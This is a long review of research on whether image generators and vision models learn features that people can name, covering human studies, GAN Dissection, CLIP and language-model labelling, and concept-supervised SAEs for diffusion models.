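A caption also leaves most of a picture unspecified. Early versions of Stable Diffusion accept at most 77 words or pieces of words, while a picture's code contains thousands of numbers. "A tabby cat sat on the window" doesn't specify the pattern of the fur or the direction of the light. The denoising network has to determine both, and mistakes in either add to its training error.

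The same network also has to work without a caption. Yeung and colleagues describe how Stable Diffusion runs its denoising network both with and without the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. The generator then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε_guided = ε_blank + w · (ε_prompt − ε_blank)

Here ε_blank is the noise the network predicts without the prompt, ε_prompt is the noise it predicts with the prompt, and w sets the strength of the effect. If the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it for one number in the code, then with w at 7.5, a common setting, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. To make this possible, developers leave out the captions of some training pictures, so the network also learns to remove noise without a caption.

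This only partly answers the caption objection. The two runs use the same weights, so training on captions may have shaped the features the network uses even when the prompt is blank. The objection is much weaker for models that never receive captions, such as StyleGAN and the image autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion.

If captions do make features easier to name, models that learn from captions should be easier to interpret. Joseph and Nanda listed this among their open problems, as an "unproven intuition" about CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They suggested comparing CLIP with a vision transformer that had learned only ImageNet classes, since a caption about a cat on a window gives more detail than the label "tabby cat". In her reply, Joseph said she expected DINO, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, to be freer of human biases than CLIP but possibly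 harder to interpret. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a later Kempner Institute study that Joseph co-wrote, examined the concepts inside DINO's successor. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could locate and describe the features of several vision models.

### Named features in generators, nameless ones in language models

Researchers have found units in GANs that match ordinary nouns, such as "tree" and "door". Generators therefore don't work entirely with nameless features, though the commenter never claimed that they did. The findings also depend on the search method, since searching with a list of nouns can only find units that match nouns.

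The share of a model's features that have names is also hard to measure, because it depends on how the researcher divides up the activations. Suppose an SAE finds ten features, five of which have names, and one of the five is "tree". A larger SAE might split "tree" into six features for different kinds of tree and leave the others unchanged. The named share would rise from 5 in 10 to 10 in 15 if all six had names, or fall to 4 in 15 if none did, even though the model is the same. A better measure would weight each feature by how much removing it changes the picture, although this too would depend partly on the method that found the features.

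Language models also have features without standard names. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company's language model learned without explicit training. One responds to broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file. Another covers words for "you" in six languages. Neither has an everyday name, but a short phrase describes each well. That may be typical of text, since it consists of words. If image generators differ, the difference should be clearest in features that people recognise but can't describe even in a sentence.

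### Should interpretability prove useful first?

Another participant in the thread found it odd that Joseph and Nanda had called it "crucial" to extend interpretability beyond language. This participant thought nobody had yet done anything useful with mechanistic interpretability in any domain, and compared the claim to insisting that research on building fusion power plants should cover more countries than the United States. They argued that the main obstacle was showing that the approach works at all, and they saw no reason why a method that solved the problem for language would fail for vision. They still considered work on images a reasonable way to diversify research.

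Joseph mostly agreed, and said the criticism might change how she presented the project. Another participant replied that interpretability aims to explain how models work, whether or not this has practical results, and that text and image models differ in important ways. In a typical language model, each word receives information only from the words before it, whereas each patch in a vision transformer can receive it from the whole picture. The objector answered that research intended to be useful should outperform existing methods on some current problem, at least in a test setting, but accepted that a young field might not be able to do that yet. Ten months later, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field still had to solve many open problems before it could deliver many of its practical benefits.

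The objection is about what researchers should work on first, not whether generators have unnamed features. But the commenter's argument suggests that a method judged by how many features researchers can label with familiar words could do well on text and still miss much of what an image generator represents. Image generators also allow the kind of practical test the commenter wanted. An unnamed feature would be useful if steering it changed a picture in a way people wanted and could not get by writing a prompt.

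## Are features learned without class labels harder for people to name?

Colin and colleagues (2026) found that people had more difficulty locating and describing features from vision models trained without class labels than features from a classifier of the same size. Theirs is the one large experiment that compares the two directly. The result fits the commenter's argument, but none of their models generates pictures, and their way of choosing features may have favoured the classifiers. Smaller studies of generators and autoencoders had less clear results.

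### Choosing between two pictures

Earlier researchers measured interpretability with a forced choice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people pictures that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then showed them two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and asked which would activate the channel strongly. People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were feature visualizations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With no examples, they did only slightly better than chance. Experts on neural networks did no better than anyone else.

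This test requires no words, so it measures how well examples can show a feature, not how well people can name it. People may not need a concept to answer. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that picks the new photograph most similar to the examples. For the early layers of one classifier, its choices matched people's moderately well.

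The test is also easy, because the two new photographs come from opposite extremes of a unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave it to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine models. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent on every model. None of the newer models beat InceptionV1, including two that had learned from captions. When the researchers used new photographs from slightly less extreme levels of activation for two of the models, scores dropped sharply. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most without being able to predict its response to images that activated it a little less, and a name based only on top-activating images could fail in the same way.

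### Right answers without understanding

Colin and colleagues suspected that people could pass the forced-choice test by elimination. They repeated it on two classifiers from the nine-model study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which show almost nothing about the feature. People still scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50 per cent.

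The weakly activating pictures were still on the screen, and they helped. In one trial from the original study, they made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn, so anyone could rule out a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit did detect.

Raw scores are hard to compare across models because the models have different baselines. In the original study, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 had the larger gain over its baseline, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

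Subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination, however. Suppose that people who understand a feature always answer correctly, and that everyone else scores at the baseline. If u is the share who understand, then:

score = u + (1 − u) × baseline

This gives a u of 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control experiment shows that forced-choice scores can't rank models that are close together, but it doesn't show which of these two is easier to interpret.

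### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests that have no wrong picture to eliminate. They used six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised classifiers, which learned from class labels. The other four are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. The researchers call these four foundation models because developers adapt them to many different tasks.

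Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained an SAE on each model's final representation, with ten times as many features as units and 38 features active at a time. They took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad groups of classes and selected the three SAE features that contributed most to predicting that photograph's class. Some features were selected for more than one photograph, so the total was between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

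For each feature, people saw a feature visualization, nine top-activating photographs and heat maps showing where the feature was active in those photographs. The instructions warned that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object. In the localizability test, people clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the semanticity test, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed their quality checks.

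To score a click, they compared it with a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the map that is no hotter than the clicked point, and m the share that is no hotter than the map's average. Then:

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so that 80 per cent of the map is cooler than average and m is 0.8. A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, and one on the hottest point scores 1. A click on a point hotter than 90 per cent of the map scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75.

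Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. Random clicks therefore score lower when a feature is concentrated in a small area. This can't explain the results, because models with concentrated features scored higher.

The researchers scored the written descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they used CLIP to measure how well each description matched small crops around the point in each of the nine photographs where the feature responded most strongly. A description paired with the wrong feature scores about 0.19. To score agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Because CLIP was also one of the models being tested, they repeated the plausibility scoring with six other models, and ViT-B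 still scored higher than all four foundation models each time.

### Classifiers came out ahead

| Model | Learned from | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
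| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The smaller classifier, ViT-S, scored less than a point higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, though its lead on agreement was clearer. The agreement scores measure how similar people's answers were in meaning, so DINOv2's score of 0.433 doesn't mean that 43 per cent of people gave the same answer.

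Captions did not give the advantage Joseph and Nanda suggested they might. CLIP scored below ViT-B on all three measures, and SigLIP came last on plausibility. Joseph's guess that DINO might be harder to interpret than CLIP fits the DINOv2 results, but DINOv3 nearly tied with CLIP on localizability and beat it on agreement.

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though it came last on localizability and agreement. When people can't name a feature properly, they may write down a familiar phrase that someone else looking at the same pictures wouldn't choose. Asking people whether a feature makes sense to them is therefore a weak test.

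The size of the localizability gap depends partly on how the heat maps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored well below ViT-B.

People may also have had a shortcut in this test, since always clicking on the main object would often hit a hot area. An earlier experiment suggests that such guesses can beat chance. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered one of two places in a photograph and asked people which version would activate a unit more strongly. People got 60 per cent right without seeing any examples of what the unit responded to, and only about 67 per cent with them.

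### Local features and broad categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain the differences between models. The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the picture. They measured it with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels in the heat map, L1 is the sum of their values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map of four pixels with values 1, 1, 1 and 1, L1/L2 is 4/2 and H is 0. If the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, L1/L2 is 1 and H is 1.

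Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). People can point to and describe the small area that a local feature responds to, but when a feature is active across half the scene, they have to guess what the area has in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, beat DINOv2 by almost nine points on localizability.

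In the nine-model study, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on the forced-choice test. The two studies are hard to compare because Zimmermann and colleagues looked at differences between single units, while Colin and colleagues looked at differences between whole models' SAE features. Colin and colleagues also used the same kind of heat map to measure locality, score the clicks and explain the features to people, so a concentrated feature may be easier to understand partly because its heat map is a clearer explanation.

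The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. This agreement had a correlation of about 0.85 with each of the three scores on one set of human judgements. On a second set, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not predict the scores. This pattern would be expected if people describe features using the broad categories they share, because a feature that cuts across those categories would be harder to put into words.

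Colin and colleagues also concluded that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but they tested only six models, which is too few to show that. They acknowledge that the small number limits their analysis. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing pictures into labelled regions was −0.77, which would be a strong trade-off if it held up, but it was not statistically significant. They suggest that foundation models may perform well partly by developing "superhuman" features that people can't readily understand. They can't tell from their data whether features are superhuman in this sense or whether people would understand them with better explanations.

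### Were the labels responsible?

The six models differ in their training data and objectives as well as in whether they were trained with labels, and any of these differences could affect how easy their features are to describe.

The choice of features could have favored the classifiers. The researchers selected features for their importance to ImageNet classification, the task ViT-S and ViT-B had learned, and took them from each model's final representation, where a classifier's features are likely to be closest to its class names. But it could also have favored the foundation models, because it left out features that don't help distinguish named classes, and those may be the hardest to name. A random sample of features could widen or narrow the gap.

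There is also some evidence that models trained with and without class labels learn similar kinds of features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) sorted SAE features into categories, including colour features and features with no identifiable pattern, and reported similar results for a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, but they don't have to produce pictures, so they may be able to ignore details of fur and shadow that a generator has to get right. If those details are the ones people struggle to name, Colin and colleagues' experiment would miss much of the problem.

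### Learning a group from examples or from a description

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) reports an older experiment that separates what people can recognise from what they can describe. It used groups of pictures formed using two models, SeLa and MoCo, that had learned without labels. Participants saw ten pictures from a group and chose which of two new pictures belonged with them. In a second version, participants read a short description of the group instead of seeing the ten pictures.

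The researchers sorted the groups by purity, which is 1 when all of a group's pictures have the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. For groups with purity between 0.5 and 0.8, people averaged at least 96 per cent with examples and at least 94 per cent with descriptions. Many groups that match no single label are therefore easy to describe. For example, one SeLa group contained beach volleyball and another contained indoor volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't separate.

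Groups with the lowest purity, between 0.3 and 0.4, gave less consistent results. For MoCo, people scored 89.8 per cent with examples but only 78.3 per cent with descriptions, as one would expect if they could recognise something they couldn't describe. But descriptions written by a captioning program raised the score to 83.7 per cent, so part of the gap came from poor descriptions. For SeLa, people scored higher with descriptions (84.2 per cent) than with examples (71.8 per cent). A phrase such as "low quality photo" can be more useful than ten examples of such photos. Each of these figures comes from only ten groups.

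These scores also depended on an easy comparison, because the wrong picture could come from anywhere in the dataset. When it came from the most similar group, accuracy with examples fell to between 55 and 75 per cent. People had learned roughly what each group was about, but often not how it differed from the group most like it. The researchers think the models had probably split the pictures into too many groups.

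### People describing generators and autoencoders

The broadest comparison that includes a generator comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people described in a sentence what the most active regions of 15 pictures had in common. The networks included two versions of BigGAN, a GAN. The researchers measured how similar the three descriptions were, using a different scale from Colin and colleagues:

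| Network | Type | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | Classifier | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | Generator | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO | Learned from pictures only | 0.23 | not tested |

By this measure, people agreed about the generator's units as much as about the classifiers'. But BigGAN receives the name of a class along with its random noise, so its features aren't learned without labels. The descriptions are also very noisy. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) found that labelling every unit "depictions" matched the descriptions better than any real explanation method did.

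In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) moved the random input of the image generator BigGAN a fixed distance along a chosen direction and asked people to describe how the picture had changed. From 5,120 descriptions of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets, they collected 2,800 different terms. They then estimated a direction for each recurring term, assuming that the direction for "tall red building" was roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building".

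The researchers tested these directions by applying them to new pictures and asking people which of four altered pictures matched the term. People were right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Among common terms, they did best on attributes such as colour (79 per cent) and worst on geometry (47 per cent). The generator clearly represents many properties that have ordinary names. But the vocabulary consists of words people wrote, so it can't include changes they noticed but couldn't describe.

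This study also gives a reason for caution about agreement scores, because people can agree about what changed in a picture even when the direction behind the change is arbitrary. Their descriptions of changes along random directions had an agreement score of 0.375, close to the 0.393 for the chosen directions.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), people moved a slider for each number in an image autoencoder's small latent code, trying to make the decoded picture match a target. Each picture in one set showed a simple shape, and the pictures differed only in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. People completed 75 per cent of the tasks when each slider controlled one of these properties, but only 15 per cent when the sliders controlled the five numbers an ordinary autoencoder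 had learned.

Every property in those pictures has a name, but the autoencoder's sliders were hard to understand because each one mixed several properties. The same was true of some of the InceptionV1 neurons that Gorton studied.

Ross and colleagues also used pictures of handwritten digits. Their results included only people who matched at least one of seven targets and met the other conditions. Of the recruits who used a ten-number code from an ordinary autoencoder, 42 per cent qualified, compared with 88 per cent of those who used a code from a version that had also learned from digit labels. Labels may have helped, but that version's training also encouraged each number in the code to vary independently of the others.

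Human studies of diffusion models are more limited. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) had 16 people with a background in computer vision mark whether each direction produced a smooth, consistent and easily interpreted change. It took this method from *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), which had used 11 people to study GANs. These marks record whether a change seems to make sense, and the results for DINOv2 show that this impression can mislead. *SAeUron* (2025), which applied SAEs to a diffusion model, got its descriptions from a GPT model rather than people.

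No published study appears to have applied Colin and colleagues' tests to a diffusion model or to a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. A diffusion model has no class prediction to explain, so researchers would have to select features to test in another way, such as by measuring how much the finished picture changes when each one is removed.

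## How far does a borrowed vocabulary reach?

A large network has thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers often borrow names from sources such as a list of objects, a model that matches pictures with text, or a language model. These names make features searchable, and some predict what happens when someone changes the network. But each method can only return names that its source supplies, and its score usually measures how well the best name fits, not how much of the feature that name leaves out.

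### Matching units with a list of objects

*Network Dissection* (David Bau and four co-authors, 2017) labelled the units of image classifiers by comparing where each unit was active with where known objects were. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to generators, using Progressive GANs that were each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms.

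The names came from a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of a picture to a class. This one had a list of 336 objects, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. For each generated picture, the researchers enlarged a unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and kept the pixels where the activation passed a threshold. They then compared this area with the area the segmentation network had marked as, say, "tree", using a score called intersection over union:

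IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

They averaged the top and bottom of this fraction over many pictures. Suppose that in an average picture a unit passes its threshold on 1,000 pixels, the segmentation network marks 1,500 pixels as tree, and 800 pixels are in both areas. The two areas together cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 800 = 1,700 pixels, so the IoU is 800/1,700, or 0.47. They named each unit after the class with the highest IoU.

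Real scores were often lower. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Bau and colleagues counted a label as confident if its IoU was above 0.05, a lenient standard. Two areas of 1,000 pixels each would pass if they shared only 96 pixels, because 96/1,904 is just over 0.05. For some counts they also required 75 per cent pixel accuracy, but small areas can pass that test easily because most of the picture lies outside both areas.

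Many units matched the same object. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator 65 of 512 matched sofas. Units in different layers also tended to match different things. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

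### Removing trees and adding doors

A unit can be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. To find out which units do help, Bau and colleagues switched groups of units off and on. Ablation set their activations to zero. Insertion set them to the average value they had where the object was present. The researchers defined the causal effect of a group of units on an object as:

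effect = (average amount of the object after insertion) − (average amount after ablation)

If trees covered 30 per cent of the tested positions after insertion and 5 per cent after ablation, the effect would be 25 percentage points. The researchers would then adjust that figure for how common trees are.

Objects usually depended on several units, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from 512. The researchers therefore gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1 and optimized the strengths for the largest effect, with a penalty that favoured small groups. They kept the 20 strongest units.

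In the church generator, the more tree units Bau and colleagues ablated, the more trees disappeared, while the buildings remained. In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, and ablating other groups of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it, as with chairs in a conference room.

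Bau and colleagues also inserted the same 20 door units at different places in church pictures. On a building, this produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited that building. A door appeared most readily where there was already a window or brickwork. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The researchers traced the change through the later layers, where it grew until layer 12 and grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. "Door" is therefore a good name for what these units contribute, but it doesn't describe the computation that determines where a door can go. The researchers could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

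### What the list missed

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement by showing people the top-activating images for each of 512 units in a living-room generator and asking for one or two words. Between five and nine people labelled each unit. For 201 units, at least half of the unit's labellers used the same word.

The segmentation method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201 units, and people judged 149 of the labels accurate. That is 97 per cent of the labels they rated but only 29 per cent of the units in the layer. The method may have labelled some of the remaining 311 units well, but the researchers did not ask people to rate those labels. Some of the 311 may be polysemantic, and others may need a phrase or have no name, but the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

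For the other 47 units, people agreed on a word but the method had no confident label. One unit responded to letterboxing, the blank stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures, but the segmentation network had no class for it. A longer list of classes could include letterboxing because it is an ordinary term, but wouldn't help with features that have no name.

The labels could also be wrong when a picture was unlike anything in the segmentation network's training data. Distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator led to labels such as "sky" and "building". These mistakes are much like those of the emoji logit lens.

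Bau and colleagues found the most useful units in the study by looking at images, without using the list. They viewed ten top-activating images for each of 512 units and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units that went with visible flaws. They then ablated all 20 and tested the result on pictures that had activated those units strongly. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random ablation.

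The word "artefact" means that the result looks wrong but doesn't describe how it looks. People could still recognise these features, and ablation showed that the generator used them. This is the kind of practical benefit that critics of interpretability had asked for, and nobody had to name the flaws to get it.

### Choosing the nearest word

CLIP offers a much larger vocabulary than a segmentation network because it represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. A researcher can therefore name a feature by finding the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's activations for small patches of pictures. Their starting point for naming a feature was this rule:

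name = the word v for which cos(d, T(v)) is largest

Here d is the feature's direction, T(v) is CLIP's vector for the word v, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

This rule always returns a word, even when none fits well. In a three-dimensional space, suppose the vocabulary has two words, "fur" at (1, 0, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1, 0). A feature with the direction (0, 0.28, 0.96) scores 0 for "fur" and 0.28 for "grass", so the rule names it "grass". But only 8 per cent of the feature's squared length (0.28²) lies along the "grass" direction. The rest lies along a third direction, for which the vocabulary has no word. Requiring a minimum score would catch this case, but the minimum would be hard to choose because even good names don't align perfectly with a feature.

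Wittenmayer and colleagues found that the rule worked well for general features but poorly for specific ones. Their SAE learned broad features first and used later ones to add detail. A feature for leatherback turtles might therefore encode only what distinguishes them from other turtles, and that difference alone may not resemble any word. The researchers looked for pairs in which a broad feature was nearly always active on the same patches as a specific one, then added the broad feature's direction to the specific one's before looking up the name. "Turtle" plus the difference could then yield "leatherback turtle".

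To test the names, the researchers asked people to describe features in one or two words. The automatic names were closer in meaning to these descriptions than names drawn at random from the same set. This is a weak standard, because even a name as broad as "animal" would probably be closer than a random one for a feature that responds only to whiskers. The researchers acknowledged that their naming could improve.

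Two of these researchers later criticised this way of naming features in *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote that a single pass of matching with CLIP takes little compute but tends to miss a concept's boundaries and the cases that contradict its name. They recommended automated tests with generated or edited pictures, for example to find out whether a feature follows colour or shape, followed by a human check. Because this would take too many resources for a full dictionary, they suggested it for the few dozen features that matter to a particular task.

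### Letting a language model write the label

A language model can write a whole phrase, which helps when no single word describes a feature. Ferrando and colleagues compared descriptions based on top-activating images with those based on steering. They also tried combining the two by steering the model while it processed a feature's five top images. They used SAEs with 8,192 features each on the vision parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

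The researchers scored the descriptions in several ways. For one score, a segmentation network marked the area that matched the description in new pictures, and they calculated its IoU with the area where the feature was active. For another, a diffusion model drew pictures from the description. The score was the probability that one of these would activate the feature more than a random photograph would, so 0.5 is chance. These results come from the versions in which the top images showed only the active areas:

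| Model | Score | Top images | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | IoU | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 3 | Generated pictures | 0.723 | 0.675 | 0.788 |
| InternVL3 | IoU | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.228 |
| InternVL3 | Generated pictures | 0.768 | 0.655 | 0.823 |

The combined method did best throughout. Steering alone was worse on the test with generated pictures, though it avoided some errors caused by familiar subjects in the top images. Its descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

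Even the combined method had an IoU of only about 0.22, which means that the overlap between the described area and the active area was about a fifth of the total area they covered. The measurement may explain part of the mismatch, because the researchers counted any activation above zero as active. The descriptions could also have left out part of what the features respond to.

Free-text descriptions do capture some properties that a list of nouns would miss. Steering one feature produced a description that began "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines". The description of another feature combined a blurred background with a sense of depth. Both features were in a model trained on captions, although earlier researchers had reported such features only in DINOv2.

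Many features still lacked a good description. For each feature in Gemma 3, Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three descriptions, then discarded the feature if that description's IoU was below 0.2 or the generated pictures activated the feature too weakly. About 5,000 of 7,690 features remained, so roughly a third failed a fairly low standard. The researchers assumed from the start that a sequence of words can explain a feature, and they did not investigate whether the discarded features had no name, were badly described or were faults of the SAE.

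In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) reused existing labels instead of writing new ones. They took an SAE that other researchers had trained on a language model's text activations and whose features already had labels. They then trained the link between a vision model and that language model so that the SAE could reconstruct activations from pictures. To interpret a picture, they looked up the labels of the most active text features.

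For each layer, another model checked the three most active features and recorded a match if at least one label described something visible. With DINOv2 as the vision model, the new training roughly tripled the average match rate. But a layer can count as a match even when two of its three labels are wrong. The training also pushes visual activations towards directions that text features can express, so the higher rate partly reflects what the link was trained to do.

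The borrowed labels worked for steering. Kravets and colleagues changed the activations for the image patches showing one object, then scored the language model's new description of the picture from 0 to 2. When they replaced one object with another, their method averaged 1.46, compared with 0.99 for the best method that steered the vision model directly. They acknowledged that a text SAE can interpret only visual concepts that the language model also represents, and that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features.

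### Fitting features to chosen concepts

All these methods find features first and look for names afterwards. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, argued that this order works badly for diffusion models. Words give researchers a natural reference point when they interpret a language model's features, but a picture that strongly activates a visual feature usually contains many correlated properties. A smile, for instance, changes the mouth, cheeks, eyes and overall shape of the face, so it is unclear which feature should have the name "smiling". He and colleagues concluded that unsupervised features don't give reliable control over generated pictures, and proposed using the names during training:

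1. They trained an SAE without labels on activations from the narrowest layer of a diffusion model's denoising network. It had 65,536 features for 512 channels.
2. For each concept, they trained a linear map from the SAE's features to a change in the network's activations. The training used CLIP to reward edits that moved a picture from "face" towards "smiling face", for example, and penalised other changes to the pixels.
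3. They ranked the SAE features by the size of their weights in this map and used the highest-ranked feature to steer the model during the noisier half of the denoising steps.

To measure precision, they used a classifier that scores 40 facial attributes:

precision ratio = (average change in the target attribute) / (average change in the other attributes)

If an edit changed the score for "smiling" by 6 and the other scores by 1.5 on average, the ratio would be 4.

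He and colleagues compared their method with five image-editing methods on 32 pictures per attribute. Theirs had the highest ratio for all five attributes, with a large lead for smiling (4.47, against 3.36 for the next best method) and a tiny one for big noses (1.06 against 1.04). But when they repeated the scoring with three other classifiers, a rival method called SwiftEdit did better on smiling every time. They advised using the ratio only for comparisons within one classifier.

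This experiment included no unsupervised SAE for comparison, so it doesn't show that supervised features give better control than unsupervised ones. Other researchers have steered diffusion models with features from unsupervised SAEs.

He and colleagues provide some evidence that single features match named concepts poorly. A simple classifier using only the highest-ranked feature could tell smiling faces from others 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 16 features it reached 99.3 per cent. For big noses, the figures were 67.5 and 81.8 per cent. In both cases, information about the concept was spread over several features.

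Steering with one feature nevertheless gave more precise edits than steering with several. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the edit follows a direction in the linear map, which the researchers had trained to add a smile, rather than the SAE feature's own direction. A clean edit therefore shows that the map learned to add a smile, but it doesn't prove that the SAE feature represents only smiling.

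This kind of supervision is useful to someone who already knows what to control, but it can't reveal an unnamed feature because every concept begins as a written phrase. The precision ratio also misses properties that have no label. If an edit added a smile and also changed the grain of the skin in a way that none of the 40 attributes covers, the ratio could stay the same. He and colleagues recognised this limit, and it was one reason they chose the strength of their edits by eye.

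### Do automatic labellers overlook details without names?

A vision-language model takes in both pictures and text. If such models handle nameless details badly, using them to label features could hide the features that are hardest to name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested how well these models match details between pictures. They marked a point in one picture and asked the model which of four points in a second picture corresponded to it, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

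The researchers sorted more than 23,000 questions by whether the points were on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, or parts without one, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. In a more controlled version, models matched either familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles.

The researchers also tested whether the information was available inside the model. They compared its activations for the marked point with those for the four options and chose the most similar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

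| Detail to match | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning in words | Comparison of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The activations contained much more information about squiggles than the model's answers did. Reasoning in words made those answers worse, because the model wrote inaccurate descriptions of the squiggles and then relied on them. When parts had names, it often wrote down the name and looked for a part with the same name in the second picture.

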